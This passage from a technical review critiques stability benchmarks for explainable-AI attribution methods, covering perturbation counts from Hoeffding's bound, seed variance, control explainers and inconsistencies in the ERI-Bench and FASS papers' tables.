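Sengupta and colleagues recomputed the scores with Euclidean, cosine and Wasserstein distances to check whether the choice of distance affects their conclusions. The resulting explainer rankings had Spearman correlations of at least 0.92. This suggests that the broad order is stable, but with seven explainers, a correlation of 0.92 still allows two pairs of neighbours to swap places, including the top two.

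### How many perturbations are enough

Average drift over random perturbations is an estimate, and Hoeffding's inequality limits its error. If the distances come from n independent draws and always lie between 0 and 1, the probability that their average misses the true drift by η or more is at most 2e^(−2nη²). Setting this equal to a failure probability p and solving for n gives

n ≥ ln(2/p) / (2η²)

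For an error of 0.05 at 95% confidence, p is 0.05 and n is at least 3.689/0.005, or 738. Sengupta and colleagues derive the same formula but report about 600. Their other figures are also too low:

| Error | Confidence | ln(2/p) / (2η²) | ln(1/p) / (2η²) | Figure in Sengupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 95% | 185 | 150 | about 150 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 738 | 600 | about 600 |
| 0.05 | 99% | 1,060 | 922 | about 920 |
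| 0.02 | 95% | 4,612 | 3,745 | about 3,750 |

The published figures match a one-sided version of the bound. The 500 perturbations used in the experiments guarantee an error below about 0.061 at 95% confidence, which agrees with the ±0.06 in the worked example.

The proof defines the score as 1 − drift, but the guarantee also holds for 1/(1 + drift), because the difference between two such scores is never larger than the difference between their drifts.

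The requirement that distances lie between 0 and 1 is a bigger problem. Sengupta and colleagues write that cosine distance meets it automatically, but cosine distance reaches 2 when two attributions point in opposite directions. Distances between 0 and B require B² times as many draws, so cosine distance needs 2,952 draws instead of 738.

Euclidean distance has no upper limit unless the tester normalises or clips it. Suppose an attribution moves by 1,000 on one perturbation in a thousand and otherwise stays the same. Its true drift is 1 and its true score is 0.50, but 61% of tests with 500 perturbations would miss the jump and give a perfect score of 1. Clipping each distance at 1 restores the guarantee, but it also reduces the drift to 0.001 and hides the size of the jump.

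Some ERI-Bench scores seem to be computed from unbounded distances. For the random explainer under noise, the main table lists 32.56 on the motion data, and the appendix mentions negative scores that one plot shows without their minus signs. A score can be negative under 1 − drift but not under 1/(1 + drift). If 32.56 is a negative score missing its sign, the drift is 33.56. The motion data have 561 features, and the average Euclidean distance between two independent vectors of 561 standard normal numbers is 33.5. The match suggests that the experiments used 1 − drift and an unnormalised distance, at least for this explainer.

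When the assumption holds, Hoeffding's bound is conservative because it uses only the range of the distances. If their standard deviation is 0.1, about 16 draws give an error of roughly 0.05 at 95% confidence. A small pilot run can estimate the standard deviation.

### Why more perturbations don't replace seeds

The figure of 738 applies to one input and one trained model. Results also vary with the choice of inputs, the training seed, the explainer's random steps and the type of model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP attributions differ between models of different types even when their predictions agree.

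Suppose a test trains S models from different seeds and applies M perturbations to each of the same N inputs. If the sources of variation are independent, the variance of the average drift is approximately

σ²(seed)/S + σ²(input)/N + σ²(rest)/(S·N·M)

The last term combines the perturbations with the explainer's randomness, provided the explainer draws new random numbers each time. More perturbations shrink only this term. For a single fixed input, the middle term drops out. If the standard deviation is 0.05 between seeds and 0.2 between perturbations, the standard error is:

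| Seeds | Perturbations per seed | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 500 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 5,000 | 0.016 |
| 40 | 125 | 0.008 |

Using ten times as many perturbations barely changes the standard error, while using four times as many seeds halves it with the same total of 5,000 explanations as in the first row. Treating those 5,000 distances as independent would give a standard error of 0.003, about a fifth of the true value.

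The ten published ERI-M scores for the electricity model vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.047. Sengupta and colleagues calculate 95% intervals as 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, which makes them slightly too narrow for ten seeds. The t distribution, which allows for the small sample, gives a 95% interval of 0.863 to 0.931 around the mean of 0.897.

Bogaert and colleagues handle the seeds differently because they measure stability by correlation, which can't exceed 1 and is therefore skewed near the top. They transform each model's correlation r with the average explanation into

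F = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r))

They then average F over the m models, add and subtract two standard errors, and transform the limits back into correlations. If F averages 1.1 with a standard deviation of 0.3, the correlation is 0.80, with an interval of 0.78 to 0.82 for 100 models and 0.72 to 0.86 for 10. Longer texts make each correlation more precise, but they don't make up for having few models. The interval is probably a little too narrow, because it treats the correlations as independent, even though the average explanations used to compute them share most of their models.

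When comparing explainers, testers can remove much of the variation by running both on the same models, inputs and perturbations. Suppose two explainers get these invented scores:

| Seed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First explainer | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Second explainer | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Difference | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

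The first explainer does better on every seed, and the difference of 0.03 has a standard error of only 0.0045 when the scores are paired by seed. Treating the two rows as separate samples raises the standard error to 0.052, which makes the difference look as if it could easily be chance.

A bootstrap can turn such differences into an interval. The tester draws five seeds at random with replacement, keeps all the inputs and perturbations that belong to each, recalculates the average difference, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Resampling individual perturbations instead would repeat the mistake of counting 5,000 distances as independent. With too few seeds, the interval tends to be too narrow. Three seeds, for example, allow only ten different resamples.

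### Combining the components

Sengupta and colleagues offer four ways to merge the ERI components into one number: the mean, a weighted mean, the geometric mean and the minimum. Consider two invented explainers:

| Explainer | ERI-S | ERI-R | ERI-M | ERI-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.40 |
| Q | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

P is better on three components and much worse over time. The winner depends on the rule:

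| Rule | P | Q | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.81 | 0.78 | P |
| Weighted mean, 10% for ERI-T and 30% for each other | 0.90 | 0.78 | P |
| Weighted mean, 40% for ERI-T and 20% for each other | 0.73 | 0.78 | Q |
| Geometric mean | 0.77 | 0.78 | Q |
| Minimum | 0.40 | 0.75 | Q |

The mean lets strong components make up for a weak one. The geometric mean, the fourth root of the product of the four scores, penalises a low score more heavily. It is unusable if a component is negative, like SHAP's ERI-M score of −0.29 on the motion data. The minimum suits settings where any failure is unacceptable, but sampling error biases it downward. If all four true scores are 0.80 and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05, the lowest estimate averages about 0.75. Because the components use different distances, the component whose distance produces the lowest scores may set the minimum for every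 explainer.

Sengupta and colleagues sensibly recommend reporting the uniform mean together with the minimum, but their formulas for the mean and geometric mean use only four components, leaving out ERI-D. The choice of components also affects the mean. On the brain recordings, the scores averaged over explainers are 0.99 for both ERI-S and ERI-R, 0.86 for ERI-M and 0.58 for ERI-T. The mean is 0.85 with ERI-T and 0.95 without it, and Sengupta and colleagues describe ERI-T as relevant only to some tasks.

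### How much the metric changes rankings in practice

The largest body of evidence on this question dates from 2024, when Klein, Lüth and colleagues, in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, introduced the benchmark LATEC. It applies 17 explainers and 20 metrics to images, 3D volumes and point clouds, for a total of 7,560 combinations. Six of the metrics measure robustness. On images, they rank the explainers very differently:

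| Explainer | Local Lipschitz | Max-sensitivity | Continuity | Relative input | Relative output | Relative representation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1 | 1 | 13 | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Expected Gradients | 9 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 8 | 12 | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Integrated Gradients could appear to be the most stable of the 17 explainers in a paper that reported only max-sensitivity, but near the bottom in one that reported only relative stability. The disagreement may be partly due to the relative measures' sensitivity to scores near zero. The four explainers with the sparsest maps in LATEC (LRP, DeepLIFT, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input) all rank between 11th and 15th on relative input stability.

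Klein and colleagues also tested whether the metrics agreed on an explainer's rank more closely than random rankings would. For robustness on images, the metrics agreed significantly more closely than random rankings in only 40% of cases on average, and in 11% for Integrated Gradients.

Rankings also depended on the type of data. LIME had the worst average faithfulness rank on images, 14.7 out of 17, and the best on point clouds, 5.2 out of 14. Within one type of data, rankings changed little between datasets and network architectures, except for LRP and the Grad-CAM family. Using Meta-Rank, Duan and colleagues had found much larger differences between datasets and networks. They measured faithfulness only by removing pixels, in two orders, whereas LATEC uses 11 faithfulness metrics, and combining them may smooth out some of the variation.

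Klein and colleagues criticise the common practice of averaging normalised scores from a few metrics, because outliers and skewed distributions can dominate the result. They rank the explainers separately under each metric, then report the average rank and its standard deviation. For example, Integrated Gradients has an average robustness rank of 8.3 on images with a standard deviation of 5.2. Such a large spread is a sign that the average describes none of the six results.

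Average ranks still depend on which metrics are included. The three relative measures give nearly identical rankings and together make up half the weight. Counting them as one would leave Expected Gradients first, but its lead over Integrated Gradients would shrink from 4.2 places to 0.9.

Variants of a single metric can also disagree. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) compares soft and hard versions of metrics that measure how well an explanation matches a reference. For each explainer, it ranks several kinds of reference by how well the explanations match them. On its synthetic 3D data, the soft and hard rankings agreed moderately, but for two explainers they had different references in first place.

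A metric can also fail to produce a usable ranking. In *DocXEval* (2026), a benchmark for models that read documents, monotonicity and infidelity could not statistically separate the explainers on one of three tasks. *DocXEval* concludes that these metrics provide no meaningful results on that task, but the same pattern could occur if the explainers were equally good or the sample was too small. A protocol should therefore report such cases as ties and state how large a difference the test could have detected.

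## Control explainers and the limits of a stability score

A control explainer is a deliberately uninformative explainer that testers add to a benchmark to see what score it gets. The simplest one returns the same vector for every input and every model, so its attributions never change and its stability score is perfect. On the bank's model, gradient times input had an ERI-S of 0.76 at σ = 0.1, while an explainer that returned (1, 1) for every applicant would score 1.

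### ERI's control experiment

Sengupta and colleagues compared gradient times input with three controls. The constant explainer always returns the same vector, and the mean-attribution explainer always returns the average attribution. They don't define the third, the label-only explainer, but its name suggests that its attributions depend only on the label.

They measured stability with ERI-T, the score for consecutive inputs, and usefulness with top-k R². The tester selects the k features that an explainer ranks highest and trains a linear model to predict the target from them. Then

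R² = 1 − (squared error of the linear model) / (squared error of always predicting the average)

A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means that the selected features were no help.

| Explainer | Drift under noise | Drift under redundancy | Drift over time | ERI-T | Top-k R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Mean attribution | 0 | 0.0003 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
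| Label-only | not given | 0 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Gradient times input | 0.14 | 0.18 | 3.87 | 0.21 | 0.87 |

The more stable explainers are less useful, and choosing by ERI-T alone would select one of the two least useful. Sengupta and colleagues conclude that reliability is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation. The constant explainer confirms that reliability isn't sufficient. But in the table, gradient times input has the lowest ERI-T and the highest R², which contradicts the claim that reliability is necessary, at least as ERI-T measures it.

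They recommend combining ERI with a minimum requirement for usefulness, but they don't set the minimum. With a minimum R² of 0.5, the label-only explainer would rank above gradient times input, with an ERI-T of 0.63 against 0.21. Gradient times input would rank higher only if the minimum were above 0.73.

The label-only explainer's R² may also overstate its usefulness. Suppose two features always equal 1, so neither contains information about the label. An explainer ranks the first feature highest when the label is A and the second highest when the label is B. If the tester keeps only the top feature of each input and sets the other to zero, the inputs become (1, 0) for A and (0, 1) for B. A linear model can then predict the label perfectly, because the choice of feature reveals it.

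This requires selecting features separately for each input, which the paper doesn't specify. The gap between 0.87 and 0.23 suggests that the testers did this. If they had ranked the features once by average attribution, gradient times input and the mean attribution would have selected the same ones.

In a separate test on the electricity data, top-k R² was 0.72 for Integrated Gradients, 0.69 for DeepLIFT, 0.61 for SHAP, 0.42 for mutual information, 0.39 for HSIC, 0.33 for permutation importance and 0.10 for random attributions. Sengupta and colleagues infer that explainers with a high ERI are more useful. To do so, they count mutual information and HSIC as low-ERI methods, although both have near-perfect ERI scores elsewhere in the paper.

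### When to draw a random control

A random explainer should get a poor stability score if the tester draws a new random vector for each query, but not if the tester draws one vector and reuses it. Sengupta and colleagues use both definitions. In one example, the attributions are independent random vectors, and the explainer is unstable. In a later proof, they draw one vector, return it for every query, and find that the explainer meets all their axioms except the one on redundancy. Both results are correct, because the second explainer is constant.

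A tester could also draw one vector for each input and keep it when the model changes. With 10 features, standard normal scores and Euclidean distance, two independent vectors are about 4.4 apart on average, which gives these scores:

| Random control | ERI-S | ERI-M |
|---|---|---|
| One vector for everything | 1 | 1 |
| One vector per input | 0.19 | 1 |
| A new vector at each call | 0.19 | 0.19 |

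Testers can easily create a constant control by accident. They often reset the random seed before each call to make their runs repeatable, which makes the generator produce the same vector every time.

Euclidean drift depends on scale, so dividing the random explainer's scores by 100 raises its ERI-S to 0.96, even though it returns a new random vector at each call. With cosine distance, two independent random vectors are 1 apart on average at any scale, which gives a score of 0.50.

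*Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) compares LIME, SHAP and DiCE, which looks for small changes to an input that would change the prediction, with a random explainer used for calibration. It runs each explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular datasets and estimates the distribution of the attribution scores. The input and model stay the same, so any spread comes from the explainer's own random steps. The random explainer therefore needs to draw a new vector of scores for every run, because a vector drawn once and reused would have no spread. Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline would also give the same scores on every run, so this kind of test can't distinguish it from a constant explainer.

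### MCIR's perfect scores

The main results of ERI-Bench include another explainer that never drifts, MCIR, which Sengupta and colleagues developed. Its drift is 0.0000 in all 12 tests, which cover noise, redundancy, time and model updates on three datasets. According to a footnote, the drift is zero "by construction", so these entries are assumptions rather than measurements.

Sengupta and colleagues defend including MCIR as a reference method. They write that its design enforces invariance to redundant inputs, which makes it a useful reference point for interpreting ERI-R and ERI-T, and that its high scores reflect this design rather than preferential treatment. They distinguish this from the trivial invariance of a constant explainer, since MCIR's attributions supposedly still vary with the input and the model.

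This defence could justify a zero for redundancy, but not for the other three kinds of change. A drift of exactly zero over time means that MCIR returned the same vector throughout the series. Zero drift between checkpoints means that its attributions didn't respond to changes in the model. An explainer that behaved this way would be trivially invariant by the paper's own definition. The proof that MCIR satisfies the axioms doesn't support the zeros either, because it shows only that the drift approaches zero as the noise does.

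A usefulness score would help show whether MCIR differs from a constant explainer. The text lists MCIR among the methods with a high top-k R², but neither table of R² values includes it. A constant explainer would mark the top of the scale just as well, without the risk that readers take it for a recommendation. Besides using MCIR as a reference point, Sengupta and colleagues also cite its scores as evidence that methods like it are more reliable than SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

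The entries for mutual information and HSIC have a similar problem. The drift columns list 1.0000 for both, but according to a footnote, these are normalised dependence scores, not measured drift. The paper attributes their near-perfect reliability to their being constant by definition. In the experiments, however, it estimates both separately in the neighbourhood of each input, which should make them vary.

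### Explaining an unstable model

A more basic objection to stability scores is that a faithful explainer of an unstable model ought to be unstable. Sengupta and colleagues make this precise with a condition they call local faithfulness. For some constant c > 0 and every input x′ close enough to x,

d(E(x), E(x′)) ≥ c · |f(x) − f(x′)|

Local faithfulness requires the attribution to change by at least a fixed fraction c of the change in the output. If f jumps at x, arbitrarily small perturbations can change the output by at least some fixed amount η, so the attribution must change by at least cη. But stability requires the change in the attribution to shrink to zero with the perturbation, so no explainer can be both locally faithful and stable at x.

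Suppose a bank's model returns 1 for incomes of at least 3 and 0 for lower incomes. For an applicant with an income of exactly 3, symmetric noise lowers the output to 0 half the time. With c = 1, the average drift is at least 0.5 and ERI-S is at most 0.67, however small the noise is.

Most neural networks are continuous, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them, but a steep rise has nearly the same effect. If the output rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 between incomes of 2.99 and 3.01, noise with σ = 0.1 limits ERI-S to about 0.68 at an income of 3.

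Local faithfulness is a poor test of whether an attribution is right. An explainer that credits the whole output to the first feature meets the condition with c = 1, even if the model ignores that feature. The plain gradient of the bank's linear model fails for every c because it is the same for all applicants while their outputs differ. Sengupta and colleagues use the gradient of a linear model as their example of perfect stability. Integrated Gradients with a fixed baseline meets the condition with c = 1/√d because of completeness.

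Two suggested ways around the impossibility result are smoothing the model and relaxing the stability requirement. Smoothing is reasonable for a developer who can change the model, but not for an auditor, who has to explain the model in use.

A benchmark could relax the requirement by averaging over nearby inputs or by measuring stability only away from the jumps. Averaging means explaining a different function. The applicant with an income of 3 has an output of 1, but the average output under symmetric noise is 0.5. Avoiding the jumps, as the prediction-invariance condition partly does, stops the test from penalising justified changes, but it also excludes applicants just below the threshold, who may have the most use for an explanation.

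Testing every explainer on the same unstable model doesn't make the comparison fair if one explainer's output doesn't depend on the model at all, since a constant explainer would still come first.

### Randomising the model

Testers can detect constant explainers by making a change that should alter the attributions. *Assessing the Reliability of Visual Explanations of Deep Models with Adversarial Perturbations* (Valle, Pimentel and Veloso, 2020) describes two such tests by Adebayo and colleagues. The parameter-randomisation test compares a trained network's attributions with those of an untrained network with random weights. If they hardly differ, the explainer is insensitive to the model's parameters. Guided backpropagation failed this test. The data-randomisation test instead uses a network trained on randomly shuffled labels, and attributions that hardly differ show that the explainer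 is insensitive to the relationship between inputs and labels.

A constant explainer fails both tests, but uninformative explainers can pass:

| Explainer | Stable under input noise? | Changes when the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Yes | No |
| New random vector at each call | No | Yes |
| One random vector for each set of weights | Yes | Yes |

An explainer that returns one random vector for each set of weights meets both requirements, although its output does not depend on the input. Comparing successive training checkpoints would detect it, because even a tiny update to the weights would produce an unrelated vector.

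Yang and colleagues object that randomising the weights changes the function being explained, so a mismatch between an explanation and a prediction could come from either the explainer or the altered model. This objection matters less for a pass-or-fail check, where the tester changes the function on purpose and only needs to see whether the attribution changes. But it is a good reason not to rank explainers by how much their attributions change, since nobody knows how large the change should be.

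They also criticise sensitivity tests, including max-sensitivity, for setting targets that attribution methods can't reach in practice. A constant explainer does reach the target of zero change, which is arguably a bigger problem.

Yang and colleagues score benchmarks on four criteria: whether the model stays the same, whether the input distribution stays the same, whether the correct attribution is known, and whether the metric responds to differences between attributions. Their own benchmark, which plants a trigger pattern in the model, gets the highest score, 3.5 out of 4. As with MCIR, the method's developers also chose the criteria on which it scores best.

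### Testing the metrics

Control explainers can also show whether a metric works. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024), in *Meta-evaluating stability measures*, tested max-sensitivity and average sensitivity, which averages the changes instead of taking the largest. They used perfect, robust explanations from a decision tree, which should score well, and then random explanations and predictions, which should score badly.

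Neither metric identified the random explanations as wrong, and Miró-Nicolau and colleagues conclude that both are unreliable. ERI-S is also based on an average distance, so it may have the same weakness. The earlier example with small random scores shows one way this can happen.

A different approach is to check whether a metric ranks explainers consistently across inputs. Gomez and Mouchère (2023), in *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification*, treat each image as a judge that ranks the explainers. They measure the agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic used in psychological testing:

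α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for chance agreement, and negative if the images disagree more than expected by chance.

Suppose three explainers rank 1, 2, 3 on one image and 1, 3, 2 on another. The squared differences are 0, 1 and 1, so their mean, Dₒ, is 0.67. The average squared difference between any two of the six ranks is 1.6, so α is 1 − 0.67/1.6, or 0.58. If the ranks on the second image were 3, 2, 1, α would be −0.67.

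Tomsett and colleagues had already used alpha in this way and found that faithfulness metrics ranked explainers very inconsistently from image to image. Gomez and Mouchère suspected that the masked images used by these metrics were too unlike the training data, so they added masked images, adversarially perturbed images or both to the networks' training. They also tried a loss function that makes a network's confidence a better guide to its accuracy.

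The study compared eight training settings using 12 explainers, eight faithfulness metrics and five datasets, with 100 to 200 test images from each dataset. It reports significant improvements in agreement, depending on the metric, dataset and explainers. The consistency of a benchmark therefore depends partly on how its models were trained. But a ranking that is more consistent on a specially trained network may not hold for the network people use.

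An average ranking can be reliable even when agreement between single images is low. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the reliability of an average over N images as Nα/(1 + (N − 1)α), so an alpha of 0.1 still gives a reliability of 0.92 for 100 images. But the average is weak evidence of which explainer is best for any particular image.

Alpha could also be applied to stability metrics, but control explainers would inflate it. Suppose the stability ranking of three explainers varies randomly from image to image, so alpha is about 0. The tester adds a constant explainer, which always ranks first, and a random one, which always ranks last. Over many images, alpha rises to 0.8, although the ranking of the original three is still random. Alpha should therefore be calculated without the controls.

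*Unpacking the Evaluators* tests how much metrics depend on their thresholds, such as a cut-off that counts only the top 10% of features. It varies the threshold and records the share of settings for which the metric stays roughly constant. It labels this share low, medium or high, using cut-offs that divide all the results into thirds. These labels are relative, so about a third of the results would count as highly stable even if every metric depended strongly on its threshold.

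## How completely published benchmarks specify their tests

A benchmark paper can omit a number that the result depends on, such as the noise strength, even if it names its datasets and explainers. The table compares ERI-Bench, OpenXAI, LATEC and FASS. "Missing" means the benchmark has such a test but the paper doesn't give the value, and "conflicting" means the paper gives incompatible versions.

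| What a protocol must fix | ERI-Bench | OpenXAI | LATEC | FASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models and datasets | Stated | Stated, or the user's own | Stated | Stated |
| Strength of input changes | Missing | Left to the user | Set in the code | Stated |
| Range of redundancy levels | Missing | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Checkpoint spacing | Missing | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
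| Rule for changed predictions | Missing | Stated | Reportedly missing | Stated |
| Distance between attributions | Conflicting | Stated | Stated, for six metrics | Stated |
| Final score | Conflicting | Stated, one per metric | Stated, as an average rank | Stated |

OpenXAI is also a software library, so users can run its metrics with their own settings. Its three relative measures take a maximum over "nearby" inputs, so the result depends on the distance the tester chooses. For example, the function 1 − max(0, 1 − x) has a gradient of 1 at x = 0.95. Within a distance of 0.04 the gradient is constant, so relative input stability is 0, the best possible value. Within 0.1, some inputs lie just above 1, where the gradient is 0. The attribution then changes by 100% while the input changes by about 5%, which raises the measure to about 19. Both values assume that the predicted class stays the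 same.

LATEC's entry on changed predictions comes from a comparison table by Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar, which is weak evidence. The table is wrong about OpenXAI, and it lists a rule for Quantus that their own text describes as an assumption. Their reference for LATEC also has a different title and mostly different authors from the paper by Klein, Lüth and colleagues.

### Missing settings in ERI-Bench and FASS

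The ERI-Bench and FASS papers both date from 2026 and use some of the same explainers, so they can be compared more closely. The FASS column describes that paper's main text.

| Field | ERI-Bench | FASS |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | Not in the paper, which links to a repository | Public ImageNet weights, but nothing on the new final layer for COCO |
| Choice of test inputs | Missing | Numbers stated, selection missing |
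| Integrated Gradients baseline | Stated (zero) | Stated (zero) |
| Integrated Gradients steps | Missing | Missing |
| Samples for SHAP methods | Stated (100 background samples) | Missing |
| Altered copies per input | Stated (500) | Stated (one for each kind of change) |
| Random seeds | Number stated, values missing | Missing |
| Control explainers | Stated | None |
| Spread of stability scores | Checkpoint test only | Missing |

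Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar publish their code and per-image scores, so other researchers may be able to recover some of the missing values. The most important is the sample count for GradientSHAP, which averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the input. With a single baseline of zero and no added noise, GradientSHAP approaches Integrated Gradients as the number of samples grows. The two methods' FASS scores are within 0.05 of each other, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar infer that random sampling does little harm to stability. That inference holds only for the number of samples they used, because fewer samples would widen the gap.

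They also call all five of their image changes deterministic, but one is Gaussian noise, which is repeatable only if the seed is recorded.

For ERI-Bench, the appendix guide promises a section on perturbation design, redundancy construction, checkpoint sampling and the choice of distance. The section consists of a definition and a remark, and neither contains a number. The rest of the paper doesn't supply the missing values either:

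- **Noise scale.** Sengupta and colleagues give no value for σ or for the cap on the noise's average length. They describe results for electricity demand "across all perturbation levels" without listing the levels.
- **Range of α.** The starting value α₀ has no number, although the synthetic experiment runs from 0 to 1. For the brain recordings they use x₂ = αx₁, with no noise term. The second channel is then perfectly correlated with the first at every α above 0, so α changes its size and not its redundancy.
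- **Checkpoint spacing.** The epochs chosen in the electricity experiment are all 5, 10 or 15. This suggests a checkpoint every five epochs, but the paper doesn't confirm it.

Readers can't compare a published noise score with a new one without knowing the noise level, σ. Integrated Gradients has an ERI-S of about 0.997 on the brain recordings, which means a drift of about 0.003. If σ was 0.1, the explainer is very stable at that noise level. If σ was 0.001, a smooth explainer's drift at 0.1 would be roughly 100 times as large, or about 0.3, and its score would be about 0.76.

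It is also unclear how long a rerun takes. Sengupta and colleagues write that ERI adds 10–15% to the running time of explainers such as Integrated Gradients and SHAP, but the table they refer to lists only gradient times input. In that table, one explanation takes 0.0001 seconds and the full ERI calculation takes 0.0268 seconds, over 250 times as long. A ratio of this size is expected, since a test with 500 noisy copies needs 500 extra explanations. The 10–15% figure could be right only if those explanations had already been computed.

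### Opposite results on the same images

Both papers test Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10 with a zero baseline, and their results look contradictory. Sengupta and colleagues report an ERI-S of 0.9921 and call the method stable. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar give it 0.540 out of 1. In the latter test, the 100 highest values before and after a change have an average Jaccard index of 0.121, or roughly 22 shared values.

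Several differences in protocol could explain this. FASS enlarges the images, uses networks trained on ImageNet and includes rotations, while ERI-Bench uses a ResNet-18 and noise of unknown strength for ERI-S. The metrics also differ, and many of the highest values can change places while the Euclidean distance stays small. Both results may be correct, but without the noise scale, readers cannot work out how much of the gap comes from the noise and how much from the metric.

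### Auditing ERI-Bench's main results table

Sengupta and colleagues label the entries in their main results table as drift, so that higher values mean less reliable explanations. For Integrated Gradients, they discuss nine of the twelve entries with a number elsewhere in the paper:

| Data and test | Table entry | Score if the entry is a drift | Score given elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain recordings, noise | 0.9968 | 0.501 | about 0.997 |
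| Brain recordings, time | 0.0236 | 0.977 | 0.9769 |
| Brain recordings, checkpoints | 0.6824 | 0.594 | about 0.68 |
| Motion, noise | 0.9966 | 0.501 | about 0.9966 |
| Motion, redundancy | 0.9964 | 0.501 | about 0.996 |
| Motion, checkpoints | 0.3227 | 0.756 | about 0.32 |
| Electricity, noise | 0.9977 | 0.501 | 0.997–0.999 |
| Electricity, time | 0.9486 | 0.513 | 0.95–0.97 |
| Electricity, checkpoints | 0.9309 | 0.518 | about 0.93 |

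Eight of the nine entries match the other figures only if they are already scores. The ninth, for brain recordings over time, matches if it is a drift and the reader converts it with 1/(1 + drift).

A second table in the appendix treats even that entry as a score. It lists the differences between datasets in the average score of seven explainers. MCIR, mutual information and HSIC each have the same value on every dataset, so they don't affect the differences. The time entries of the other four (Integrated Gradients, SHAP, DeepLIFT and permutation importance) add up to 0.5366 for brain recordings and 3.7088 for electricity. Subtracting the second sum from the first and dividing by seven gives −0.4532, the published figure.

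The same calculation reproduces all twelve published differences. Sengupta and colleagues therefore treated 0.0236 as a low score in the appendix but as a low drift in the main text. They conclude from the gap of 0.45 that ERI-T identifies data with real temporal structure. If all four time entries for brain recordings are drifts, as the main text assumes, and those for electricity are scores, the gap shrinks to about 0.01.

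SHAP's entry for checkpoints on the motion data is −0.2885, which can't be a distance because it is negative. The published differences are correct only if the entry is treated as +0.2885, so someone seems to have dropped the minus sign when calculating them. With the minus sign included, the checkpoint gap between brain recordings and motion data grows from 0.157 to 0.239.

The columns also contain MCIR's assumed drifts and the dependence scores for mutual information and HSIC, so they mix at least three kinds of number.

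The table's second part, which covers gradient times input and the control explainers, follows the definition. For example, a drift over time of 3.8741 gives 1/4.8741 = 0.2052, the printed ERI-T. But in the appendix, Sengupta and colleagues mistakenly give gradient times input a redundancy drift of 0.42, while the table lists 0.1781. The value 0.42 appears in a different column, "Gate Var", which they don't define.

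### Four formulas for one score

The paper contains four ways to calculate the score. Suppose an attribution changes from (3, 4) to (0, 5). The Euclidean distance is 3.16 and the original length is 5:

| Formula | Where it appears | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + drift) | Definitions of the five components | 0.24 |
| 1 − drift | Sample-size theorem and other proofs | −2.16 |
| 1 − drift/(norm + ε) | Appendix on computing ERI | 0.37 |
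| Cosine similarity | Checkpoint experiment | 0.80 |

Sengupta and colleagues don't define the norm in the third formula. Their example uses the length of the original attribution and ignores the small constant ε. They state in one remark that ERI is "always computed via the bounded transform", meaning 1/(1 + drift), but the other formulas appear later in the same appendix.

The first two formulas nearly agree for very small drifts but differ more at larger ones. A drift of 0.0032 gives 0.9968 with either formula, so readers can't tell from the noise entries which one was used.

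The random explainer's score also changes between experiments. In a test on a simulated system with known causes, it gets 0.75 for noise, 0.70 for redundancy and 0.68 for checkpoints. Compared with 0.75, Integrated Gradients' 0.99 is less impressive than it would be if a random explainer scored 0. The paper doesn't explain why the random explainer scores so much higher here than in the main results.

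### How the reading changes the ranking

For noise and redundancy, the four explainers' entries range from 0.7551 to 0.9993. If these entries are drifts, they correspond to scores between 0.50 and 0.57, and SHAP is the most stable of the four on all three datasets. If they are scores, SHAP is the least stable on all three.

Sengupta and colleagues draw conclusions that fit both readings. In the main text they call redundancy a "dominant failure mode" of widely used explainers, but in the appendix they call modern explainers "generally robust to small perturbations and mild redundancy". If the entries are scores, as most of the evidence indicates, the second conclusion fits the numbers better.

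The ranking for brain recordings over time also reverses:

| Explainer | Table entry | Rank if drift | Rank if score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.0121 | 1 | 4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.0236 | 2 | 3 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.0263 | 3 | 2 |
| Permutation importance | 0.4746 | 4 | 1 |

According to the main text, Integrated Gradients gives smooth explanations here, while SHAP and DeepLIFT are noisier. Neither ranking supports this, because SHAP ranks above Integrated Gradients if the entries are drifts, and DeepLIFT ranks above it if they are scores. The appendix gives both possible conclusions about permutation importance, describing its explanations as very unstable over time in one place and including it among the methods with stronger stability over time in another.

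These problems don't show that ERI is a bad idea. Average drift and 1/(1 + drift) are both well defined once a tester fixes the distance and the transformation, and most of the table's errors are in labels, signs and formulas. The underlying attributions may be correct, and anyone who has them could recompute each entry with one formula and publish a consistent table. Until then, the table is weak support for any ranking of explainers.

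### Problems in FASS

FASS specifies its image changes and its score far better than ERI-Bench does, but its reported counts are inconsistent. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report about 70,000 images, while the datasets they list contain up to 80,000. Their total of 6.4 million explanations equals 80,000 images times five changes, four networks and four explainers, whereas 70,000 images would give 5.6 million. Both totals assume that every altered image is explained, but their pipeline explains only images that keep their predicted class, which would require far fewer explanations.

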